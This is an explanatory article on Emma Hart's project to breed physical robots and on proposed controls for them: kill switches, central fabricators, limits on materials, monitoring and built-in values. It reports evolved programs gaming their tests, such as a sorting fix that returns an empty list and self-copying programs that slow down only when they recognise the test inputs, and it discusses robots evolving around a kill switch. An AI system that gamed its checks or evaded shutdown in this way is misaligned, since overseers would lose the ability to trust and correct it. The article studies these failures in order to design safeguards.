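# Emma Hart on the control and governance of robots that evolve and reproduce

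## Emma Hart's work and how robots are made to reproduce

Emma Hart is a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University. She works in evolutionary computation, in which programs find good designs by imitating biological evolution. Her university profile, *Emma Hart*, lists a chemistry degree from Oxford and a doctorate from Edinburgh on applying ideas from the immune system to computing. She joined Edinburgh Napier as a lecturer in 2000, became a professor in 2008, edited the journal *Evolutionary Computation* from 2017 to 2023 and was elected to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 2022. The press knows her mainly for Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), a 2018 to 2022 project that set out to breed physical robots, and for her warnings that such robots could get out of control.

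Hart led ARE with Ágoston Eiben, a professor of artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam; Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol; and Andy Tyrrell and Jon Timmis of the University of York. When Winfield announced the project in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018), he wrote that they had spent about five years trying to get it funded. Edinburgh Napier was responsible for the "ecosystem manager", the software that controls which robots mate. According to the University of York's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* page, the team aimed to build a facility where robots reproduce and a whole colony evolves to perform tasks that users set.

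The first use they had in mind was nuclear decommissioning. Britain has about a dozen old nuclear plants to dismantle. Nobody knows exactly what they look like inside, so an engineer can't say in advance whether a robot for the job should roll or walk. The same problem arises on other planets, on a larger scale.

### Artificial evolution

In artificial evolution, people or machines repeat a cycle of variation, selection and inheritance to produce better designs. A program starts with a batch of random designs and tests each one. The better designs become parents. The program copies them with random changes, or mixes two of them together, and tests the results in turn. Its programmers specify how to score a design, but not what a good design looks like.

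In *Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robotic Ecosystems*, Hart traces the method to a joint plate that engineers at the Technical University of Berlin optimised in 1965, and to a nozzle three years later. NASA has flown satellite components designed by a program that uses this method. According to Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here*, Jason Lohn, the engineer behind them, recalled that one looked like a bent paper clip, and it outperformed the human designs.

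The drawback of evolution is that most candidates fail. This waste hardly matters when the candidates are small files, but it is a serious problem when they are physical robots with plastic parts and batteries.

A robot's offspring inherit an altered form of its genotype, the digital blueprint that specifies its body and its controller (the software that drives the motors). In ARE, the blueprint for the body is a small mathematical network, which Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*. Software feeds the network the coordinates of every point in a three-dimensional grid, and the output determines whether plastic goes there and whether a ready-made part, which the team calls an organ, attaches there. People still choose the organs, the scoring rule and the way mutation works, but they don't design the robot. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World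 Robot Evolution*, calls this second-order design, which means designing a process that designs robots.

### One robot, from parents to offspring

A new robot begins as a file. Software creates the file by randomly mixing two parents' genotypes and making some random changes, or by randomly changing a single parent's genotype. The hard part is building a robot from the file. Creating the file is entirely digital and can use existing methods, as Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Evolution*.

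Many files describe a robot that can't be built. The body may have no motors, or it may have a plastic overhang that the printer can't produce without scaffolding. The ARE team tried two remedies, and Angus and colleagues found problems with both. Throwing out the unbuildable designs ended so many family lines that a few survivors took over the population. Automatically repairing the designs kept more variety but weakened the link between genotype and body, so a small mutation might change the body a lot or not at all.

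If a design passes, the project's fabricator, RoboFab, builds it. A 3D printer makes the skeleton out of cheap plastic. While the skeleton is still stuck to the printer's plate, a robot arm pushes in the "head organ", a box holding a battery and a Raspberry Pi (a small, inexpensive computer). The arm then grips the head, pulls the skeleton free and sets it on a stand. Next, the arm clips on wheels, joints, sensors or castor balls, draws a cable out of each powered part and plugs it into the head. The team chose ordinary headphone cables because their round, tapered plugs still go in when the arm is slightly off target. The robot receives its controller over a wireless link.

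Printing accounts for nearly all the time it takes to make a robot. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024) report that printing takes four hours and three minutes on average, plus about 25 minutes for the plate to cool and three to six minutes to attach the parts. They expected a laboratory to make about ten robots a week. At that rate, 100 robots would take ten weeks, and 1,000 would take nearly two years.

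The finished robot is often bad at using its body. Its parents' controllers suited their own bodies, and random mixing may leave it with a leg that its controller can't move properly. So it goes through a stage that Eiben calls infancy, in which the body stays fixed while a learning program tries one controller after another. To show why this is worthwhile, Eiben supposes that a body takes 12 hours to make, a controller ten seconds to compute and install, and a test one minute. Trying 1,000 new bodies then takes about 501 days, while trying 1,000 controllers in one body takes less than a day.

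A new robot doesn't have to start from scratch, either. Léni Le Goff, a colleague of Hart's, and the rest of the team built an archive of controllers that earlier robots had learned. According to *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), a new robot inherits a controller only from older robots with the same number of sensors and motors.

In the experiment that Buchanan and colleagues report, the robots were then scored on how well they explored a square arena about two metres across, with barriers in the shape of a cross and a floor of 64 tiles. The score for each run was the share of tiles the robot visited. Each robot first ran ten times with the controller it had used in simulation. It then tried 80 variants of that controller, and the robot's score was its average over ten more runs with the best variant.

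The score largely decides whether a robot breeds, but the team also considered how varied its offspring would be. They measured this by mutating its genotype 100 times in software and comparing the resulting bodies with the original. Of five physical robots, the top-ranked one supplied the founders of four new simulated populations, the second supplied three, the third two and the fourth one, while the fifth left no descendants.

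### The reality gap

Although the aim was to evolve real robots, physical robots were also used to start simulated populations because simulation is faster. A computer can test hundreds of designs while a printer makes one. But a simulator is a simplified model, with approximate friction and sensors that give cleaner readings than real ones do, and a robot that does well in simulation often does much worse once somebody builds it. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

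The gap between simulation and reality is harder to deal with when robots breed, because it varies from body to body. Buchanan and colleagues took six evolved robots that scored almost the same in simulation, between 14 and 18 tiles each. In the real arena, the wheeled robots kept catching on the edges of the tiles, while the legged ones generally came closer to their simulated scores. All six improved after the learning stage, and the wheeled robots seemed to gain the most. A team will therefore tend to breed legged robots if it chooses parents before learning and wheeled ones if it chooses them afterwards, without necessarily intending to.

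ARE ran physical and simulated evolution together. Physical and simulated robots share one genotype format, so one of each can be the parents of the same child, and the team can print that child, simulate it, or do both. In *We're teaching robots to evolve autonomously*, published in The Conversation in February 2021, Hart described the pair as a virtual "mother" and a physical "father". Simulation is faster, while the physical robots provide genotypes that have worked in the real world. The published experiment used a simpler exchange than the one Hart described. The team built designs produced in simulation, then started the next round of simulation with mutated copies of the best physical robots.

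### What ran, and what people still had to do

After the project's first year, Eiben told Communications of the ACM that he wanted "generations and generations" of complex robots in the real world by the end. He also wanted an evolved robot that could enter a mock-up of a nuclear plant, take a temperature reading and bring back a sample.

The team developed the fabricator first, and in September 2019 they showed its arm in Bristol assembling a small robot that drove on two wheels. Buchanan and colleagues later ran the full loop on a small scale, alternating four rounds of simulation with four rounds of hardware. Ten simulated populations produced 500 designs, five of which were built, and the whole experiment produced 20 physical robots.

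Their results are encouraging but limited. Before any learning in the real arena, the second physical generation scored well above the first, but the third scored lower than the second. Buchanan and colleagues suspect that evolution in simulation had shifted towards designs that transfer badly to hardware, perhaps ones that start poorly and learn well. This is hard to tell with five robots in a generation, and the team wants longer runs and a second task before drawing conclusions.

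Several physical generations did run, but with human help. RoboFab's arm has no camera, so it reaches for each part where the part should be, and most of the assembly failures happened because a person had put a part down slightly out of place. Other failures came from cables that missed their sockets and from a dropped connection between the computer and the gripper. One fault can ruin every step after it, so somebody has to watch. Buchanan and colleagues, including Hart, write that near-complete autonomy from people is "not yet feasible".

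An earlier experiment had produced more robots, but much simpler ones. In 2015 Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robot arm to glue cubes together into robots, and evolved them in hardware over ten generations of ten robots each. The robots had no sensors, and an external computer controlled them. Even with such simple machines, Eiben notes, construction was hands-free in only some of the experiments.

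Angus and colleagues are unusually frank about the ARE hardware, which they decline to present as "a successful system for others to replicate". Much of the trouble came from decisions that had looked harmless. The head takes up so much of the printer's plate that it leaves only about 75 millimetres around it for the body. Because the printer builds upwards from a flat plate, the underside is always flat, though that is where shape would help a ground robot most. The team also required every skeleton to include a ring of plastic around the head, so that organs would always have somewhere to attach. With these constraints, evolution produced many flat, ring-shaped robots.

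Electrical power also limited the designs, and in practice the system could support at most four walking legs with two joints each. The team had chosen a weak type of battery because it was safer for robots that might one day recharge themselves unattended, and they concede that this ambition hindered more realistic goals.

Some odd solutions still emerged. One robot had two wheels on one side and four castors on the other, and it drove straight only because the castors caught in the gaps between the tiles. Another did not sense obstacles, but had a wedge of plastic that steered it around their corners.

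### The forecasts, and the position in 2026

Robots like these are nothing to fear. Hart's warnings are about what might come after them, so it matters how soon that could happen. Members of the project made several forecasts in 2021, including one by Matt Hale, the Bristol researcher who was building RoboFab.

| Forecaster | What was to come | When |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield, April 2021, in Digital Trends | The entire ARE process running automatically at the press of a button | Within about 12 months (a hope) |
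| Hale, April 2021, in Digital Trends | A fully autonomous system evolving robots that do a real-world task | "Several decades away" |
| Eiben, July 2021 | A fabricator, a training facility and a test arena working as one | Five to ten years |
| Eiben and colleagues, November 2021 | The first robots that reproduce and evolve (semi-)autonomously | Likely within a decade |

Hale and Eiben disagree less than they seem to, because Hale meant complete autonomy and a real job, whereas Eiben and colleagues meant the first working examples, which their "(semi-)" allows to be only partly autonomous. Eiben classifies such systems by whether people help with selection, reproduction, both or neither. By that measure, the 20-robot experiment arguably counts as semi-autonomous, since a formula ranked the parents while people tended the fabricator. Only Winfield's hope has clearly passed its date, and it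 was not met. Eiben's window of five to ten years opened in the summer of 2026.

As of December 2026, the ARE partners have not reported a self-sustaining robot population. Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop*, say only that robot production can be automated "in some circumstances". In 2024, Hart also published a method with Etor Arza and Le Goff for ending lengthy tests early, which is directly relevant to the time problem. Her 2025 publications include work on robots that monitor wildlife and a test of how robust problem-solving rules are when large language models and evolutionary algorithms produce them together.

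Others in the field also still work in simulation. *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, from April 2026, studies virtual robots. In *Machines designing Machines*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote, Hart now includes large language models alongside evolutionary computation as a way to automate robot design. She still says full automation depends on combining them with advances in materials, printing and assembly. Those advances matter because better design software does not shorten a four-hour print.

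## What Hart has said about risk and human control

Hart has discussed the dangers of robots that evolve mainly in two short articles for general readers, one in the Guardian in June 2021 and one in New Scientist in February 2022. In both, she says people should be able to stop robots from reproducing. Yet four months before the Guardian article, she wrote in The Conversation that evolving robots for other planets means removing the human from the loop.

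### Statements in 2021

Engineers say there is a human in the loop when an automated process can't finish a cycle until a person does something. The practical case for removing that person is that nobody on Mars can nudge a misplaced part back into position, as people had to do for RoboFab, or redesign a robot that keeps getting stuck. The title of the Conversation article, which the University of York's *Media* page gives in full, ends with "so they can adapt to life alone on distant planets".

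But people can do several jobs in a loop like this. They might design the robots, choose the parents, load the fabricator, approve each new robot or watch the finished ones at work. "Removing the human from the loop" could mean automating all of these jobs or only some of them. A team could automate design, parent selection and loading, for example, and still have people approve each new robot and watch it at work.

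In the Guardian, Hart called for robot "breeding farms" to operate under controls as strict as those on genetically modified crops. She also called for a button to shut the process down, limits on raw materials, and measures against harmful behaviour. A farm has a boundary and somebody in charge, so the image already resembles the centralised reproduction she recommended the following year.

The crop comparison makes sense because a crop can multiply after its maker releases it, and a mistake can then spread without anyone repeating it. But the comparison exaggerates what present robots can do. A seed contains nearly everything it needs to start the next plant, whereas an ARE robot can't make anything without RoboFab. Hart uses crops to show how strict the controls should be, but she does not turn the comparison into a legal proposal. Controls that strict would suit the machines she expects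 later.

In her TED talk of the same year, Hart describes robots that breed autonomously and robots whose breeding a person guides, but she doesn't discuss risks. The talk had more than 1.8 million views by May 2025, according to the podcast Robot Talk (2025), which interviewed her that month.

The person who guides the robots' breeding is like an animal breeder. Winfield made the comparison with farming when he told Digital Trends that the team was developing "the machine or robot equivalent of artificial selection". A dog breeder chooses which dogs mate but can't choose the details of the puppies. A robot breeder would likewise have considerable power over many generations but little over any single robot. In ARE's 20-robot experiment, a formula did most of the selecting.

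Overseeing safety is also a different job from breeding better robots, because the overseer has to be willing to have no next generation. One person could do both, but someone whose project depends on the next batch of robots is badly placed to decide to stop.

In October 2021, Hart gave an online talk for the University of York called *Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robotics Ecosystems*. The challenges she lists in the abstract are technical: manufacturing robots autonomously, searching a huge range of body shapes, and developing "novel forms of control". Control here means the software that moves the robot. The abstract contains no warnings about risk, but the talk was about engineering, so their absence is weak evidence of her views.

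### The warning in New Scientist

Hart made her fullest statement in February 2022, in *Meet the robots that can reproduce, learn and evolve all by themselves*. She writes that the team has not reached its goal yet. She hopes for robots that can adapt to difficult and changing surroundings without direct human oversight, and she acknowledges that the project has ethical implications.

In a passage quoted by the science news site ZME Science, Hart writes that the opportunities are great in principle, but "things might get out of control", and people might create robots whose unintended behaviour causes damage or even harms humans. She wants people to think about this now, while the technology is in development.

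She then suggests safeguards, such as limiting the materials available for building new robots, or continually monitoring the evolved robots and using the results to build models that predict future problems. But she says the "most obvious and effective solution" is a centralised reproduction system with a human overseer who has a kill switch.

Hart's warning is cautious. She says that something might go wrong, without giving a probability or a date, and ZME Science reports that she also describes progress as slow. ZME Science is less careful and says the team has already created robots that reproduce "with no human input", although RoboFab still needed people's help.

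Hart doesn't explain in the quoted passage how control would be lost, so her remedies are hard to judge. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked with Eiben on the related problem of machines that would copy themselves on the Moon to build infrastructure there. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, he and Eiben distinguish two dangers. A population of machines might grow without limit, or individual machines might change in form and function in ways nobody wants.

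Hart warns of unintended behaviour, which is the second danger. Limits on materials mostly address the first, because a shortage of plastic and motors keeps the number of robots down but doesn't control how each one behaves. The kill switch helps with both dangers, but only once somebody uses it, and it leaves the existing robots running. Of Hart's safeguards, monitoring is aimed most directly at behaviour, but she emphasises it less than the switch.

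The proposals work better together than separately. Monitoring could show the overseer when to press the switch, and limited materials could contain the damage if the overseer pressed it too late. Hart doesn't spell this out, and in the quoted passage she doesn't say who the overseer should be or what should count as a reason to stop. The word "effective" therefore rests on an assumption that a person will notice trouble in time and be willing to act on it.

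The New Scientist passage puts more weight on a person than the Guardian article does, because it adds an overseer. It also adds predictive models, although these may be a more specific version of the earlier "measures against harmful behaviour". Both include limits on materials and a means of shutting everything down. The quoted passage contains nothing like the crop comparison.

It is unclear whether her position has developed since then. Robot Talk's description of the May 2025 interview concerns algorithms that evolve robots' designs and control systems for particular uses. It doesn't mention risk, but it is only a few lines long. Hart has also written a textbook with Eiben and Karine Miras, *Robot Evolution: From Evolutionary Robotics to Physical AI*, which Springer scheduled for July 2026. The publisher presents robots that evolve and learn "on the job" as the long-term vision and doesn't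 mention control. None of the book's ten chapter titles refers to ethics, safety or governance, although the final chapter, "Outlook", could cover them. These sources don't show that she has changed her mind, and her 2022 proposal remains the most specific one she is known to have made.

### Automated design, human permission

Hart hopes for robots that adapt without direct human oversight, but in the same article she asks for a human overseer. The two positions may be compatible, because the word "direct" leaves room for indirect oversight. The ARE team also uses the word on the project's page at York, where it describes a long-term vision of robotic ecosystems that live and work for long periods "without the need for direct human oversight". Yet the same team set out to build a facility for robot reproduction.

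Those two ambitions are compatible if machines design the robots and people keep the right to decide whether each one gets built. Software could mix genotypes continuously, and the robots could work unsupervised, with their performance determining which become parents. But there would be no new robot until the facility printed one. Ellery and Eiben describe much the same division, in which genotypes can recombine freely but one production centre builds all the robots, and human operators can shut it down.

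This division is the most natural way to make Hart's statements consistent, though she doesn't set it out herself. It works quite well for the first job the ARE team had in mind, in which the robots would go into a nuclear plant where people can't follow, while the fabricator stayed outside with its overseer. The overseer would have to decide whether the next robot should be built, but wouldn't need to see every corner of the plant.

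If the overseer approves every file, requiring permission only adds a delay. But rejecting many files will change the course of evolution, and could cause the same loss of variety that the ARE team caused by throwing out unbuildable designs.

People can also learn only so much from a file, because of the reality gap and because each robot still has to learn to use its body. A person who approves a blueprint approves a body and a starting controller, but can't be sure what the robot will do a day later. On Earth, a simple remedy is to build the robot, put it in a pen and watch it.

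### On another planet

A radio signal takes roughly three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are, so nobody on Earth could take control of a robot in time to stop it from breaking something. But the delay hardly matters for permission to build. Asking Earth and getting a reply would add at most 45 minutes, plus whatever time people needed to think, to a job that already takes more than four hours.

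NASA has overseen the Curiosity rover on Mars in this way since 2012. Ashwin Vasavada, the rover's project scientist, describes the routine in Robohub's *Mars rovers give scientists a ground-level view of the red planet* (2026). At the end of its day, the rover sends its data to Earth through an orbiter. A few dozen engineers and scientists then have three hours to check its condition, study the data and agree on what it should do next. They spend another four hours writing the commands and checking that they are safe. The rover is ready to receive them when the Sun rises on Mars.

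A similar shift could easily handle requests to reproduce, since at ARE's expected rate of production it would have one or two designs to consider each day. But it could not supervise every robot's work as closely as NASA supervises Curiosity's. If one rover takes a few dozen people most of a working day, a hundred robots would take thousands of people, and the robots would be unfamiliar machines that nobody had designed. That is a good reason for people to keep control over the robots' reproduction but not over their daily work.

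The harder problem is that no overseer would be on Mars to cut the power if the kill switch failed, as one could on Earth. The switch on Mars is a message, and it works only if the antenna, the software and the fabricator all do. So it matters what the fabricator does when no message arrives. If it keeps building until told to stop, a broken antenna leaves the overseer with no control, whereas the same fault stops reproduction if the fabricator needs new permission for each robot.

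Hart's phrase "kill switch" suggests the first arrangement. The second is much safer at a distance, but a colony that lost contact couldn't replace its broken robots. Even when the equipment is working, the Sun interrupts communication with Mars for about two weeks roughly every two years.

Watching a new robot in a pen would also be less reassuring on Mars. People would see only what the colony's own cameras and sensors sent back, so a faulty sensor could keep them from noticing a faulty robot. Ellery and Eiben warn that when people try to steer learning and evolution, "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives an illusion of control. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a switch that usually works is better than none, but it fairly describes the position of an overseer who approves robots based on reports that nobody can check.

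Limits on materials may be more reliable than the switch, because they don't depend on a signal. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people could stop them from multiplying by no longer sending salt from Earth. Ellery and Eiben note that this would not work on Mars. ARE's robots, however, depend on a ready-made head organ. If a Martian colony had 50 heads and no means of making more, it could never have more than 50 working robots. It could still move heads from old robots to new ones, so evolution would continue within that limit.

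Ellery and Eiben reject full centralisation as impractical for their own project because one central factory can't grow exponentially, which is the main attraction of self-copying machines. In their example, each machine makes two more in every generation, so the population reaches about two million after 13 generations. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to build industry across the Moon, but much less so for Hart's explorers, where a few well-adapted robots might be enough.

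The stakes are also lower on a distant, uninhabited planet, because the harm to humans that worries Hart couldn't happen there. A bad generation of robots could wreck the mission or the site it was meant to study, but that is a smaller loss than an injured person. This wouldn't hold if the robots were terraforming the planet, another use Hart mentions, and settlers had started to arrive.

Requiring human permission for each new robot could therefore work on Mars, provided that reproduction stays slow and stops whenever contact is lost. It could not work on a journey to another star, which ZME Science reports Hart has in mind as a distant application. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so robots there would wait over eight years for an answer to a request to build one more. No one could usefully oversee them, and a kill switch would be pointless, so people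 would have to decide everything before launch, perhaps with a built-in cap on the number of generations, which Ellery and Eiben suggest for their own machines.

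## How centralised reproduction and other safeguards would work

Hart names her safeguards in a few sentences and doesn't explain how each would work. *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*, published in November 2021, three months before her New Scientist article, gives a fuller account of the risks of breeding robots and several ways to control them. Eiben wrote it with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. Hart has written technical papers with Eiben but is not an author of this one, so its arguments are not necessarily hers.

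### Three risks

They start from second-order design, in which engineers design a breeding process instead of designing the robots directly. These engineers have no finished robot to check for dangers, so they have to build precautions into the process. Evolution would also produce many failed robots, and any of these physical machines might do harm. Big changes often come from old features taking on new uses, which are hard to foresee.

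Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. Multiplication means that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips a region of its crops. Maladaptation means that a trait helps robots do their task but harms people. For example, robots might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. Domination means that robots become so capable and dependable that they arrange people's lives, as parents do for a child. People would lose some autonomy even if nobody got hurt.

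Robots don't need to be clever to pose the risks of multiplication and maladaptation. Eiben and colleagues think animal-level intelligence could be enough for significant harm, because robots have bodies and might cooperate as ants and wasps do. The risk of domination is more speculative. A kill switch would be little use against it, since people who had come to rely on the robots would not want to press it.

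The best evidence is for maladaptation, though it comes from software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolution meeting a goal in ways that nobody intended. Karl Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures to move across land and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. In another case, researchers used GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it, on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

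These stories can't show how often surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for them and chose the best of 90 submissions. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably selection for something the researcher didn't intend. Sims noticed the problem and changed his set-up, so he lost only time. A physical robot that evolved a similar shortcut might break something before anyone noticed.

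Fumiya Iida, who helped build the arm that glued cubes into robots in 2015, is much less worried. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he calls the arm a "mother" and the robots its children. Each child had one to five cubes, and the best of the last generation crawled twice as fast as the best of the first. Iida agrees that such systems need careful monitoring, but he argues that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand why each piece works, so evolving robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control".

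Iida is right about his own robots. The children couldn't reproduce, and all of them came from a single arm that somebody could unplug. "Always" is harder to defend. Sims wrote the rules of his experiment and still didn't expect creatures that fell over, and Iida reports designs that surprised his own team. An engineer can know how the parts work without being able to predict what selection will do with them. Iida's robots stayed under control mainly because one machine made all the others.

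### The central facility

Eiben and colleagues would deliberately keep reproduction confined to one or a few centres, where people could count the robots, limit how many each centre makes in a day and test each new robot before letting it out.

Winfield gave Digital Trends a practical reason for preferring centralised reproduction: with a central piece of hardware, "it's easy to stop the process". He wanted to avoid accidentally creating von Neumann replicators, self-copying machines of the kind the mathematician John von Neumann described in the 1940s. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben also recommend central facilities and are wary of any robotic equivalent of laying eggs, pregnancy or cell division.

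A centre can count and limit only the robots it makes itself. Digital Trends reported that the ARE team planned to publish its designs so that others could build the same system. This would help research, but every new facility would need its own overseer and daily limit.

People could test for safety at two points. The first is before a robot is built, when they could check its genotype and destroy the genotype if it failed, as Eiben and colleagues suggest. But the filters that Eiben describes only reject designs that can't be built or couldn't operate. The second point is the end of infancy, when a robot in Eiben's scheme has to pass an examination in skills such as walking and avoiding obstacles before it may breed. A safety test could be added there, but somebody would have to decide what it measures, and a robot that passed could keep learning and later behave differently.

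A test can also favour whatever it fails to detect. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. When he varied the inputs, the survivors were programs that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, which gave them a reasonable chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each family line.

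Ofria's test removed the fast-copying programs it could detect, so the ones it missed went on multiplying, without any intention of deceiving him. The same could happen at a robot centre, though much more slowly, because evolution gets far fewer attempts when each robot takes four hours to print.

### The kill switch

The idea of a kill switch predates the ARE project. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) worried about "runaway evolution", by which they meant uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features. They argued that supervisors would need a way to shut the system down, because robot companions and tiny medical robots inside patients couldn't do their jobs if they were isolated as dangerous germs are in laboratories. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) repeated this argument in *Embodied artificial evolution* and added that robots might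 evolve a way around the switch. They called this the "Jurassic Park problem", after the story in which dinosaurs breed although their makers had tried to prevent it.

The meaning of "kill switch" has narrowed since 2011. In 2011 and 2012, individuals were meant to decide for themselves when and with whom to mate, and the kill switch would shut down the system. A separate "freeze switch" would stop further evolution without killing the population, once it had the features people wanted. In 2019, Ellery and Eiben described a kill switch at a central production centre that would halt all reproduction but let existing robots carry on, which is closer to the earlier freeze switch than to the earlier kill switch.

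Somebody would still have to deal with the robots already out in the world. An ARE robot stops when its battery runs down, but robots that could recharge themselves, which the team hoped to have one day, would each need an off switch or a person to collect them.

The number of robots involved depends on how fast the population grows before somebody presses the switch. Suppose, as an illustration, that there are ten robots at the start and none ever breaks down. In one case, a central facility has three production lines that each make a robot every four hours, so it adds 18 robots a day. In the other case, there is no facility, and every robot, including each new one, copies itself once a day.

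| Time | Central facility | Robots that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| After one week | 136 | 1,280 |
| After two weeks | 262 | 163,840 |

After *t* days, the facility's total is 10 + 18*t* robots, while the self-copying population is 10 × 2^*t*. If the overseer hesitates for one day at the end of the first week, the facility makes 18 more robots, but the self-copying population grows by 1,280. Central reproduction therefore gives a slow or unsure overseer much more time to act.

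Both cases far exceed the ten or so robots a week that the ARE team expected. The facility would lose its advantage if its robots could build more production lines, because its output could then grow exponentially too. A sensible limit would cover fabricators as well as robots.

### Limits on materials

Now suppose that every robot needs a part that can't be made on site or replaced, and that only 500 of these parts exist, including those in the first ten robots. Neither population can then exceed 500. Unlike the kill switch, this limit works even if nobody is monitoring the robots. The self-copying population reaches it on the sixth day, and the population built by the central facility reaches it on the 28th.

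Winfield told Digital Trends that a robot colony sent to another planet would have a finite supply of electronics, sensors and motors, so it "cannot run away". The parts, including those in the RoboFabs, would also fail over time, and reproduction would eventually end.

This holds only as long as the robots can't make the scarce parts from what they find around them, and some people in the field hope they will be able to. Eiben imagines a facility that turns a planet's soil and atmosphere into material for its printer. Nitschke and Eiben mention an expectation that printers will be able to produce motors, processors and sensors within about a decade. Limiting materials may be the most dependable safeguard at present, but it would no longer work if the field achieved these goals.

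One safeguard is to control several materials, so that if one control fails, another still works. Ellery and Eiben borrow this approach from the Royal Navy's layered air defences. The lunar machines they propose would need salt from Earth, as well as tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from central supplies at the Moon's south pole. Without the lunar supplies, the machines couldn't make tool steel or the magnets in their motors. However, central supply points become bottlenecks as the population of machines grows.

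Ellery and Eiben would also suppress evolution by using error-correcting codes to repair copying mistakes in each machine's blueprint. Spacecraft protect their radio messages in much the same way. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, many people who want such machines for manufacturing try to prevent them from evolving. ARE can't use this safeguard because evolution is the purpose of the project.

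### Robots that choose their own mates

Decentralised designs give up much of this control, but they have advantages. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews nearly two decades of work on groups of robots that evolve without a central authority. Each robot typically measures its own performance and exchanges genotypes with robots it meets. From time to time, it replaces its controller with a new one bred from the genotypes it has collected.

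Such robots can keep adapting after deployment, in conditions nobody could have modelled beforehand. They avoid the reality gap because their controllers develop where the robots work. Many robots also test controllers at once, so each spends less time running bad ones and suffers less wear. Bredeche and colleagues report that in some tasks, such as surveillance with flying robots, this approach has done better than other evolutionary methods, especially in how quickly it reaches a good solution.

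In these systems only the controllers reproduce, while the number of bodies stays the same. If robots from a central facility could also exchange controllers in the field, closing the facility as a kill switch would stop new bodies from appearing, but behaviour would continue to evolve unless the overseer also stopped the exchanges. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines could receive messages but not send them to one another, which would prevent such exchanges.

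Eiben (2013) suggests in *Triangle of Life* that robot modules could join up by themselves to form a new robot, without a factory. There would then be no production line to switch off, although the stock of modules would still limit the population.

Keeping such a population at a steady size is difficult, even in a simulation. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) put 30 virtual four-legged robots in a square 25 metres wide and tried several rules for mating and death. A run ended early if the robots died out or their number reached 100. When the program kept only the best performers, up to a fixed number, all 20 runs lasted to the end. When death was partly random and depended on age, and robots could mate only in certain zones, all 192 runs ended early, 182 because the robots died out and ten because their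 number reached 100.

Peterson and colleagues then gave each robot a store of energy, which ran down over time and with every mating. With nine mating zones, every population died out. With 17, 85% of populations exploded. With 15, the same settings led to extinction in 45% of runs and explosion in 55%. Making death more likely in crowded places kept about 97% of populations going, but the robots got worse at walking, because good walkers found mates, gathered in crowds and died, while bad walkers survived alone.

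Peterson and colleagues conclude that it is probably better to limit the rate of reproduction, as a central facility does, than to kill robots that reproduce successfully. Their virtual robots all had the same body, and their offspring needed no parts or printing time, so the population explosions are a poor guide to how fast real robots would multiply. But the results suggest that a decentralised population won't settle at a safe size without careful design. This is another argument for letting genotypes mix freely while a central facility builds the offspring.

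### Monitoring, prediction and built-in values

Eiben and colleagues, like Hart, would monitor the robots and use the results to predict problems. They suggest recording the robots' actions, messages, sensor readings and internal processes, far more than biologists can record in wild animals.

They admit that nobody can yet predict how real robots will evolve, and that some behaviour may never be predictable. But they point out that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail. The comparison is fair as a long-term hope, but weather forecasters can check their models against many years of records, whereas ARE's full experiment produced only 20 physical robots. In the simulation with 15 zones, the same settings led to extinction about half the time and a population explosion the other half. In a case like that, even a perfect model can give only the probability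 of each outcome.

Monitoring also fails if the robots stop sharing their data. Eiben and colleagues consider this a more realistic risk than robots finding a way to reproduce outside the centre. They propose a compulsory recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield had already argued for such recorders in robots generally. In an ARE robot, the recorder would naturally go in the ready-made head organ, because mutations change the printed body and the controller but not the inside of the head.

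The remaining safeguard is to build in values by giving machines goals that rule out dangerous behaviour, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "value loading". Eiben and colleagues give the example of a robot that doesn't want to reproduce independently, and so doesn't resist the central facility. This safeguard is meant for much more advanced machines than ARE's robots, which don't have wants, only controllers that turn sensor readings into movement.

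Inherited values are a weak safeguard because they can mutate like anything else in a genotype. Eiben and colleagues would screen every new robot to check that its values are still present, and they call for new technology that keeps values fixed while the rest of the robot evolves. Engineers could already put a simple rule outside the genotype, such as a command to stop at a boundary. But a fixed rule protects people only if its wording covers every case that matters. One sorting program, for example, passed its tests perfectly by returning an empty list.

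### When robots adapt to the controls

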